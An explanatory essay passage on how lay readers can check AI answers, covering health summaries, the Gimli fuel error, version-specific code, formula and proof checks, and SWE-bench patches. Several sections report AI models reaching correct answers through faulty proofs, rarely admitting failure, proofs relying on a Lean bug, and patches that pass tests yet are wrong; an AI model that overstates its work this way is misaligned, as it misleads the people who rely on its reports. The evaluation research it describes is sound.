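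In January 2026 this problem came up in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, the Guardian had found that summaries about liver blood tests gave many numbers without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* adds that the values also depend on medication and existing illness.

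The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity that had raised the matter with Google, warned that people with serious liver disease might think their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so they may have few other signs that a "normal" reading is wrong. The charity also said the ranges in the summaries could differ drastically from what doctors consider normal, so some of the numbers may have been wrong for everybody, not just for some groups. It did not report any cases of harm.

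Google changed the summaries for these searches, but the British Liver Trust found that rewording the question could still produce a misleading summary. A better source is usually the patient's laboratory report, which normally prints the laboratory's own range next to the result. That range often takes the patient's age and sex into account. Comparing the result with the range takes no training, but deciding what the result means for a particular patient does.

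### A number without its unit

On July 23, 1983, the fuel gauges of an Air Canada Boeing 767 in Montreal were blank, so the pilots and ground staff worked out the fuel load by hand. They measured the depth of the fuel with sticks under the wings, used a table on board to convert centimeters into liters, and then had to convert liters into weight. According to the Board of Inquiry (1985) that investigated the accident, they had received the factor 1.77, the weight of a liter of fuel in pounds. Air Canada's older planes used pounds, but the new 767 used kilograms, for which the factor is about 0.8.

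The tanks held 7,682 liters. According to Code7700's *Case Study Air Canada 143*, the crew multiplied this by 1.77 and took the result, 13,597, to be kilograms. The flight plan required at least 22,300 kg, according to View from the Wing's *Both Engines Died At 41,000 Feet*, so the plane seemed to be 8,703 kg short. Dividing 8,703 by 1.77 gives 4,917 liters, and the fuelers added about 5,000. The original 7,682 liters actually weighed only about 6,100 kg, so the plane needed about 20,000 liters more. It left with about 12,600 liters, or about 10,100 kg, less than half the minimum.

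Repeating the calculation did not reveal the mistake. *If a Boeing 767 runs out of fuel at 41,000 feet*, an account on a Hawaii college's website, reports that the crew did the calculation three times, always with 1.77. They had the fuel measured again at a stop in Ottawa and made the same mistake. Looking up the factor would not have helped either, because 1.77 was on the refueler's slip and was correct for the rest of the fleet. Both engines stopped in flight, but the captain glided the plane to a landing at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

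On the paperwork, the factor was labeled "specific gravity", which is a fluid's density relative to water and has no unit. If the label had been "1.77 pounds per liter", anyone multiplying by liters could have seen that the result was in pounds. Someone with no knowledge of aviation could also have ruled out 1.77 kg per liter, since a liter of water weighs 1 kg and jet fuel floats on water.

The Board of Inquiry rejected "metric mix-up" as an explanation, calling it "simplistic and inaccurate". The plane should not have left with blank fuel gauges, and Air Canada had failed to assign responsibility for the fuel calculation. The account from Hawaii adds that the crew had never been trained to do it. The pilots were experienced, but they were non-experts at this calculation. According to the Board's *Recommendations* (1985), Air Canada later changed its charts so that staff no longer had to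 convert liters into kilograms by hand. This protected staff better than advice to check the conversion factor would have, because they had no reason to doubt it.

### Code for another release

Programming languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code) change between releases. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. A reader can look up a function and find a page that matches the chatbot's description but documents a different release from the one they use.

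*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 Python problems, each written for a stated release of one of 26 libraries, and runs their solutions with that release installed. One problem required a chart made with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, set the smoothing with a parameter named `bw`, and its solution failed the test because that version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

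The strongest models solved 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt. Most of the releases came out before the models' training data ended, so the main difficulty was choosing among versions the models had already seen. When the team returned failed attempts to the models with a test's error message, success rates typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini went from 44% to 68%.

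*LibEvoBench* (2026) tested newer models and found that most hardly take the requested version into account. They do worse on newer releases when a function has changed, but almost equally well when it hasn't. The test gave models no tools, so its results apply less to coding assistants that can install a library and run their own code. Supplying the right documentation doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model may not follow it (*When LLMs Lag Behind*, 2026).

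These errors are easier to check in software than in law, because a person can install the exact release and run the code. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) does this with both an old and a new release, and drops the tasks on which the generated code passes under both. But running the code doesn't expose every mismatch. A renamed parameter often stops the program with an error message, while a change like the one to Python's division lets the program finish with a different number.

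Library maintainers also mark functions as deprecated, meaning they still work but may disappear in a later release. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored models both with and without credit for deprecated functions. The specially adapted model that did best without that credit solved 26.83% of the tasks, and 4.88 percentage points more with it. A user who runs the code for those additional tasks today will see it succeed, but it may fail after an update.

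### Looking up the condition itself

A skeptic could object that a reader can look up all these conditions. The 60-day period is in the paragraph below the 30-day one, a drug label gives the lower paracetamol limit, and a project's files usually list its library versions. On this view, a reader can often look up whether the 30-day rule applies to their case just as they can look up the rule itself, so the errors come from haste and not from a lack of training.

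That is right about most of the examples, but a person won't look up whether a federal agency changes the deadline unless they already suspect that it matters who their opponent is. The chatbot's reply gives them search terms for the 30-day rule but not for its exception.

Readers could make up for some of this with a fixed list of questions, such as where the statement holds, as of what date or version, for which people, in what unit, and whether the source lists exceptions. Asking about place would show that the answer giving the tenant a 30-day deadline mentions no jurisdiction. Asking about the date would lead to the decision that overruled *Casey*, and asking about people would lead to the paracetamol limit for light adults. Writing the unit beside every number would have prevented the Gimli flight's fuel error. Anyone who asked about exceptions and opened Rule 4 would find the 60-day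 deadline.

A reader using the same list would miss a motion filed after the judgment, unless they followed up every exception in the rule, because none of the questions is about the stage of a case. They would also miss the *Reynolds* error, because the cited case is still good law. The list would help little with formulas, whose scope conditions may be assumptions in a derivation that nobody wrote down. Some conditions, such as "chronic malnutrition" on a drug label, are easy to find but hard to apply.

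A longer list would catch more, but writing one requires knowing what to include. Taranukhin and Shwartz's context k is such a list for law, and they say each legal system needs its own categories of authority. They estimate that drafting the claims and linking them to sources takes 10 to 20 minutes per prompt, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult ones. A lay reader can use a list that an expert wrote, as Air Canada's staff could use the new charts. An answer can serve the same purpose if it includes its own conditions, as the narrow answer about Veterans Affairs did by specifying which fact the user should verify.

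Sometimes even an expert can't tell before the deadline whether the condition is met. The 60-day period also applies when federal officers are sued personally over something they did "in connection with duties performed on the United States' behalf". A party might appeal after day 30, and a court might then decide that the act had no such connection, which would make the appeal late. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee added safe harbors for this reason, so the 60 days always apply if the government represents the officer when the court enters judgment, or files the appeal for the officer. A party can check who the officer's lawyers are. If the lawyers are private, the party can only predict how a court will read the phrase, or avoid the question by filing within 30 days.

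## What a calculator or computer algebra can show about a derivation

A derivation is a series of steps from assumptions to a formula or a number. The assumptions set the conditions under which the result applies, but references often print the formula without them. A reader can also test the derivation directly, using a calculator to repeat the arithmetic, a computer algebra program to manipulate the symbols, or a proof assistant to check a proof written in a formal language.

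### Six checks on a kidney formula

Suppose a chatbot estimates the kidney function of a frail man of 80 who weighs 50 kg and has 0.6 mg of creatinine per deciliter of blood. Creatinine is a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of it each minute, and doctors use it to set the doses of many drugs. The chatbot applies the formula for men that Donald Cockcroft and Henry Gault published in 1976:

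clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

For this man, 60 × 50 / (72 × 0.6) = 3,000 / 43.2 = 69.4 mL/min.

Cockcroft and Gault derived the formula from records of 249 patients. Daily creatinine excretion fell with age, at about 28 − 0.2 × age milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For this man that is 12 mg per kilogram, or 600 mg a day. If his blood level is steady, his kidneys must remove 600 mg a day. At 0.6 mg per deciliter, that means clearing 1,000 deciliters a day, or 69.4 mL a minute. In symbols, the clearance is (28 − 0.2 × age) × weight / (14.4 × creatinine), which simplifies to the published form. The 14.4 converts days to minutes and deciliters to milliliters.

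The table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Applied to the kidney formula | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,000 / 43.2 = 69.4 | The number follows from the inputs | Whether the formula and inputs are right |
| Units | mg per day ÷ mg per deciliter = deciliters per day | The result is the right kind of quantity | A wrong pure number, such as 27 for 72 |
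| Limiting cases | Clearance falls toward zero as creatinine rises | The formula behaves sensibly at that extreme | Everything in between |
| Numerical substitution | Both forms give 69.4 at age 80 and 115.7 at age 40 | The two forms agree at those values | Other values, unless a theorem covers them |
| Symbolic simplification | 0.2 × (140 − age) / 14.4 = (140 − age) / 72 | The two forms agree at every age | Whether either form fits the patient |
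| Formal proof | A proof assistant derives the formula from the excretion rule and a steady blood level | The result follows from the assumptions as written | Whether the assumptions hold and say what the author meant |

The chatbot's figure passes every check in the table but may still be badly wrong for this man. The excretion rule gives an average for people of a certain age and weight, and a frail man may have much less muscle than that average. If he produces 400 mg of creatinine a day, his clearance is about 46 mL/min. His low blood creatinine would then come from having little muscle, and the formula would overestimate his kidney function.

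The assumption of a steady blood level can fail too. If his kidneys suddenly stopped working, a blood sample taken a few minutes later would still show a level near 0.6, because creatinine takes hours to build up. The formula would give about 69, though his true clearance would be close to zero.

Another limiting case is relevant to the muscle problem. As creatinine approaches zero, the formula gives unlimited clearance, which is impossible. Anyone can work out that limit, but it helps to know that people with very little muscle have creatinine closer to zero. Some clinicians replace low readings in older patients with 1.0 mg/dL, which here would give 41.7 mL/min. Others think this underestimates kidney function. A calculator can produce either number, but choosing between them takes clinical judgment.

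### An interval that is too narrow

Some checks need only a calculator but are hard to think of. Suppose a report says that 75% of 2,400 customers renewed their subscriptions, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many samples, about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For a simple percentage from a sample of size n, its half-width is approximately

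1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the half-width is 1.73 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the reported one would require a sample of about 8 million customers. The reported figures can't all be right, however the company collected them.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, claims with this interval. When a model saw such a claim alone and was told to review its statistics, it named the specific flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. The models named a subtler flaw, a p-value smaller than the stated method can produce, in at most 23% of cases. For example, a permutation test gets its p-value by shuffling the data many times, and with 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000.

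Pradhan and Goley then placed the claims in a workplace message thread where other sources disagreed. The models followed the analyst more closely when given valid statistics than when given only a description of the method, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. A prompt that listed the exact checks to run made some models trust the impossible numbers less, but it also lowered trust in valid ones. A reader who asks an assistant to summarize several reports therefore can't count on it to check whether their statistics are possible, even if it could do so when shown one report.

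### Recomputing published results

The program statcheck, written by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, automates a similar check for psychology papers. It finds results such as "t(28) = 2.20, p < .01" and recomputes the p-value from the test statistic (2.20) and the degrees of freedom (28, which reflect the sample size). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Here it is about .036, so the paper reported it wrongly.

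In a 2016 study, Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. But a paper can pass statcheck even if its test was unsuitable, and the program cannot detect tests that the researchers ran but didn't report.

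A well-known recomputation in economics overturned a result in "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper compared how fast 20 advanced economies grew between 1946 and 2009 at different levels of public debt. It reported that average growth was −0.1% a year when debt exceeded 90% of annual output. Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

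Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the figure from the public data. They asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet and found that one formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The spreadsheet also omitted several early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and it gave each country equal weight regardless of how many years it had spent above 90%. With all the data and equal weight for every year, Herndon and colleagues got 2.2%.

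| Departures from the corrected calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

The total discrepancy is 2.3 percentage points. The spreadsheet slip accounts for about 0.3 points, exclusions and weighting together for 1.9, and a copying error for 0.1. The slip's share ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on which other departures are already in place.

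The exclusions and the weighting distort the average far more together than separately, mostly because of New Zealand. It had five years with debt above 90% of GDP, and its growth in those years averaged 2.6%. The exclusions left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because each country had equal weight, that one year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years. Using −7.6% instead of 2.6% for New Zealand lowered the average across the seven remaining countries by about 1.5 points.

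Anyone with the spreadsheet could have found the slip in the formula, but choosing the weights is harder. Herndon and colleagues concede that years in the same country aren't independent, so perhaps 19 British years shouldn't count 19 times as much as one New Zealand year. The choice matters much less once the missing data are restored, because weighting each country equally then gives 1.9%.

CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique* reports that Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the spreadsheet error but disputed the other criticisms. The error was also the easiest part of the story to repeat. An economist wrote on Econlib about the error's "huge impact", then added a correction after readers pointed out that it had moved the figure by only 0.3 points.

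### Agreement to billions of digits

If someone substitutes numbers into both sides of an equation, a single mismatch refutes it, but even many matching digits don't prove it. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, presented twelve equations and challenged readers to sort the true from the false. Five are exact, and the other seven are false even though their two sides agree to at least 30 digits.

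Two of the twelve concern the digits of powers of 2. If you divide the number of odd digits in each power (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by the power itself, the fractions add up to exactly 1/9. If you count even digits instead, the total matches 3166/3069 to 30 digits but is not equal to it.

The false equation treats every ten doublings as adding exactly three digits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is close to 1,000. This gives the correct number of digits for every power up to 2¹⁰², but 2¹⁰³ has 32 digits instead of the predicted 31. By then each digit adds so little to the total that the error appears only after the 30th decimal place.

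The most extreme example is a formula for π, which Calkin and Gallagher (2024) write as

π ≈ ( (1/10⁵) × Σ e^(−n²/10¹⁰) )²

where the sum runs over all whole numbers n, positive and negative. It is correct to more than 42 billion digits and then goes wrong. To see why, replace 10¹⁰ with a smaller number s, and 10⁵ with √s. With s = 1 the formula gives 3.1422, while π is 3.1416. Each increase of 1 in s adds a little over four correct digits, so at 10¹⁰ the error is almost 43 billion places out. No ordinary calculator would ever reveal it, but someone who tried a small s would find it in a minute. Bradshaw and Vignat (2023), in *Dubious Identities*, added five more entries to the collection, including some further near misses.

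For some formulas, though, a few matching values are enough to prove that two forms are equal. If two polynomials of degree d agree at more than d points, they agree everywhere. When weight and creatinine are fixed, both forms of the kidney formula are straight lines in age, so if they agree exactly at two ages, they agree at every age. To use this check, the reader has to know the theorem and that it applies to the formula.

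### Square roots and branches

A computer algebra program works on the symbols themselves, so its result can cover every value at once. But the result depends on the assumptions set for the symbols. For example, replacing √(x²) with x is wrong when x is negative. SymPy, a free algebra library for Python, leaves √(x²) unchanged by default but returns x if the code declares x positive. Mathematica's PowerExpand command makes the replacement regardless. If a reader runs a chatbot's checking code, the program could therefore confirm the step because of a declaration near the top of the code.

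Inverse functions cause similar trouble. Many angles have the same tangent, so a program that computes an arctangent has to pick one of them, and mathematicians call such a choice a branch. Suppose someone wants the area under the curve 1/(2 + cos x) from x = 0 to x = 2π. The usual method is to find an antiderivative, a function whose slope at each point equals the curve's height, and subtract its value at the start from its value at the end. A standard technique gives

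(2/√3) × arctan( tan(x/2) / √3 )

The usual way to check an antiderivative is to differentiate it. For the integral of 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π, the antiderivative (2/√3) arctan(tan(x/2)/√3) passes this check. But it equals 0 at both endpoints, which gives an area of 0. This is impossible because the curve never drops below 1/3, so the area must be at least 2π/3, or about 2.1. The true area is 2π/√3, or about 3.63.

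The antiderivative has a jump at x = π, where the arctangent switches from one end of its range to the other. Differentiating the antiderivative checks it only where it has a derivative, so this check misses the jump. In 1994, David Jeffrey and Albert Rich published a way to avoid such jumps, and SymPy now adds a term that corrects for this one. A person who takes the antiderivative from a textbook or a chatbot and enters the endpoints by hand will still get 0. A rough sketch of the curve, or a program that computes the area numerically, would reveal the mistake.

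### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a proof assistant in which an author writes both a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. This is the strongest of the six checks, and a lay evaluator only has to see whether the kernel accepts the proof. But the kernel checks the proof against the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement the author had in mind.

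Some differences come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero gives 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Lean's developers have good reasons for these choices, but someone who reads the symbols as ordinary mathematics can misunderstand a theorem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which come with a machine-checkable certificate that the item is defective. These totals can't serve as an error rate because they include several versions of the same problem sets. In one faulty problem, the problem's writer tried to express that N was the smallest period of a sequence by assuming that no smaller number was a period. Under Lean's definition, 0 is a period of every sequence, so nothing satisfied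 the assumptions. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem was easy to prove, but the proof established nothing about the sequence.

Another problem, about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, already had an error in the original text, before translation. The text gave the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. A calculator is enough to refute this. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The text had swapped x and u. Swapping them back gives x = 1 and u = 2, so y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

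Judging whether a translation is faithful is hard even for the auditors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the Lean version of an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook for omitting the condition that the vector space V is finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this condition, but it is true without it. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that overlaps with the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image as V. Any complement of the null space has these properties, and every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, under the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include.

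Lean's acceptance message can also be misleading. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a command called `apply?` report success even though no theorem had passed the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on this bug.

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a website that collects his problems. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, shared the news on the Lean community's chat forum. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

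Accounts of the case still differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended and that no one noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind-led collection that the statement came from, reports that the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Erdős stated the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out a key condition. Even a faithful formalization of either version would have been easier than the problem he intended, because without the condition it follows from a known theorem.

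Such cases are common enough that *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by whether the error comes from the translation, from something the source leaves unstated, or from a mistake in the source. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection, which now has 7,559 statements. An audit of 100 statements from one of its test sets found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these changed the meaning slightly but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only three weakened the intended claim, which lets a prover earn credit for an easier problem. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) found at least three olympiad problems with weakened or mismatched statements in miniF2F, an older test set.

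A formal statement is less likely to misstate the problem when other people wrote and reviewed it before the proof existed. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed it against the statement in an existing collection. A lay evaluator can check the history of such a statement without reading Lean code. Other mathematicians still have to judge whether the reviewers understood the problem correctly.

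### Correct answers with faulty proofs

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Checking the answer to the first problem would not reveal the faulty method. The fault does not matter to someone who needs only that answer, but it does matter to someone who uses the method again or relies on the argument itself.

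*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. People with experience of olympiad-level mathematics graded the reasoning in solutions that had reached the known answers to competition problems. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8% but o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. A model's record on final answers is therefore a poor guide to its reasoning, at least for models of that generation. The models also rarely admitted failure. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions to the corpus's problems, a model acknowledged that it couldn't solve the problem only 114 times, and all but five of those were o3's.

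Newer models have improved, but a gap may remain between getting the final answer right and writing a complete proof. On *IMProofBench* (2025), a test with research-level problems, GPT-5.4 wrote complete proofs for 49% of the problems and scored 75% on final answers. These figures don't measure the gap directly, because the final-answer score covers only the problems that have a final answer.

Expert graders also make mistakes. In the Open Proof Corpus, two graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both marked. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error. Among the AI graders the team tested, GPT-5 came closest to the human level, matching the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs in a single pass. Most models they compared were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models.

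Automatic graders can do well on average and still miss the flaw that matters in a particular proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between the average grades that an AI grader and human experts gave to 14 models, but the AI grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors in individual solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that sometimes gave high marks to solutions that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. In one of them, o3 did several correct manipulations and then rewrote a key condition incorrectly, so that a range of values seemed to satisfy a constraint that they don't always satisfy.

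## What running code and passing tests can show about a program

Anyone can run a program without understanding its code, so software seems like the field where non-experts should be best at checking answers. How much they learn from running a program depends on which inputs they try and how they know what the output should be.

### 199 correct years in a row

Suppose a chatbot writes a function to check for leap years, and the function returns true for any year divisible by 4. A user tests it on every year from 1901 to 2099 and gets the right answer all 199 times. But the function is wrong, because in the Gregorian calendar a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function correctly returns true for 2000, but it also returns true for 1900 and 2100, which aren't leap years.

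Each of the 199 trials is a test, an input paired with the output the tester expects. A collection of tests is called a test suite. Programmers often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. This function has only one line, so a single test gives 100% coverage. Coverage helps find code that no test has run, but the fault here is a rule the chatbot left out, so a coverage report has no untested line to mark.

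The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The usual reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to finish.

Some programs have so few inputs that a tester can try them all. For others, a known fact about the program can make a limited number of tests sufficient. The true leap-year rule and the function's answers both repeat every 400 years, so if they agreed for 400 consecutive years, they would always agree. The user's 199 tests cover almost half of that cycle, but a user who knew about the cycle would probably also know the rule about centuries.

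Random inputs would have worked better than consecutive ones. Under the Gregorian rule, the function is wrong for 75 of the years from 1 to 9999, so a random sample of 199 years would include at least one of them about 78% of the time.

The fault also matters more to some users than to others. A hotel's booking program won't need to handle dates in 2100 for decades, but a family-history program could accept a birth on February 29, 1900, a date that does not exist in the Gregorian calendar.

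### Knowing what the output should be

Trying 1900 exposes the fault only if the user knows that the function should return false. Someone who learned at school that leap years come every four years will see "true" and count it as a pass. Software engineers call whatever a tester relies on to determine the correct output a "test oracle". An oracle can be a calendar, a second program, an older version of the same program or the tester's memory.

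The reference used to check a program's output can itself be wrong. Microsoft Excel accepts February 29, 1900, as a date, although 1900 was not a leap year. Its developers copied the error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two would be compatible. A leap-year function that makes the same mistake about 1900 will therefore agree with Excel.

Users can judge the output of some programs themselves, such as whether a short list is in alphabetical order. But knowing the correct output of a program that calculates tax or a drug dose takes expertise. For example, a program can apply the Cockcroft-Gault formula correctly to a frail 80-year-old man and still overstate his kidney function.

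Even professionals find it hard to judge an oracle that someone else wrote. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues, 2026) examines assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program with an error if a stated condition is false. In one example, a function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion that if the function returns true, the list must contain two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold.

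The check sounds like the description, but it tests nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returns false would pass. It also ignores equal numbers, so it would reject the correct answer, true, for the list 2.0, 2.0 and a threshold of 0.5.

In the main experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten such assertions, some correct and some not. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-English comments, which a lay evaluator would depend on, gave no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and poor comments raised their confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 for assertions without a comment.

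Ten other developers thought aloud while doing the same task, and they often compared the parts of an assertion with the phrases in the function's description. This makes contradictions easier to notice than cases that both the assertion and the description leave out. The functions were short, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, so the percentages may differ for newer models or longer programs.

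### Patches that pass every test

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming, takes real problem reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then grades the patch with two groups of tests that the AI system doesn't see, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes. The patch counts as solving the issue if the tests that failed before the fix now pass, and as not breaking anything else if the tests that passed before still pass.

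A patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. The grader ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

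They then compared each patch with the developers' own fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompted a language model with both versions to write tests that would pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff ran each test 20 times with each version and discarded tests whose results varied by chance. It found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the patches.

Because a difference is not necessarily a mistake, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They classed 22 as certainly wrong and 4 as correct. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 solved the issue but broke something else, 6 solved it only for some valid inputs, 3 made needless changes and 2 contained plain errors. Half of the 22 passed every test the projects' developers had written.

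One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. If the user had turned automatic evaluation off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The AI tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would then accept a point with imaginary coordinates. The developers' fix kept the check and corrected it. Someone who had reported the issue and reran their own example would have seen the error disappear with either patch.

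The researchers couldn't classify the remaining 51 patches because the issues didn't specify the correct behavior. One issue concerned saving figures made with Matplotlib, a plotting library. With the AI tool's patch, a reloaded figure had no drawing surface, while the developers' fix kept the surface accessible. The issue didn't specify what should happen, so even people who could read all the code had no way to determine which behavior was correct.

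Wang and colleagues estimate from these results that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by a little over 6 percentage points on average. The estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong, so it may be too low.

### What maintainers accept

The maintainers who run an open-source project look at more than test results when they decide whether to accept ("merge") a patch. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

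METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is faulty. METR corrected for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate would be 50%. Merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores after this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

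The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its ordinary margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include that margin.

The gap combines two kinds of rejection. The maintainers rejected some patches because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's standards, and others because they failed to solve the issue or broke other code. Only the second kind shows that the tests passed a program that doesn't work. Someone who just wants to use a program may not care about its style, though they may care later, when somebody has to change it.

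The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus had more patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on that. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Because some passing patches had only code quality problems, the 24 points don't measure how often passing programs malfunction. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% comes closer to measuring that, but it covers different AI tools.

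METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. Several newer generations have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study. METR found some evidence that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was not statistically significant among models that were the best available at their release.

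### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail programs that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 (59.4%). Those 82 problems are about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the share with flaws could be higher because the audit didn't include the problems that o3 solved reliably.

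In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solved the problem without using that name failed before the tests checked what it did.

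In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description didn't mention. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three issues with one patch, and the benchmark's tests checked all three fixes although the description covered only one.

A model can pass such tests by reproducing an answer from its training data. One task required a parameter named `edit_only` that its description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its success on that task is as much evidence of what was in its training data as of its programming skill.

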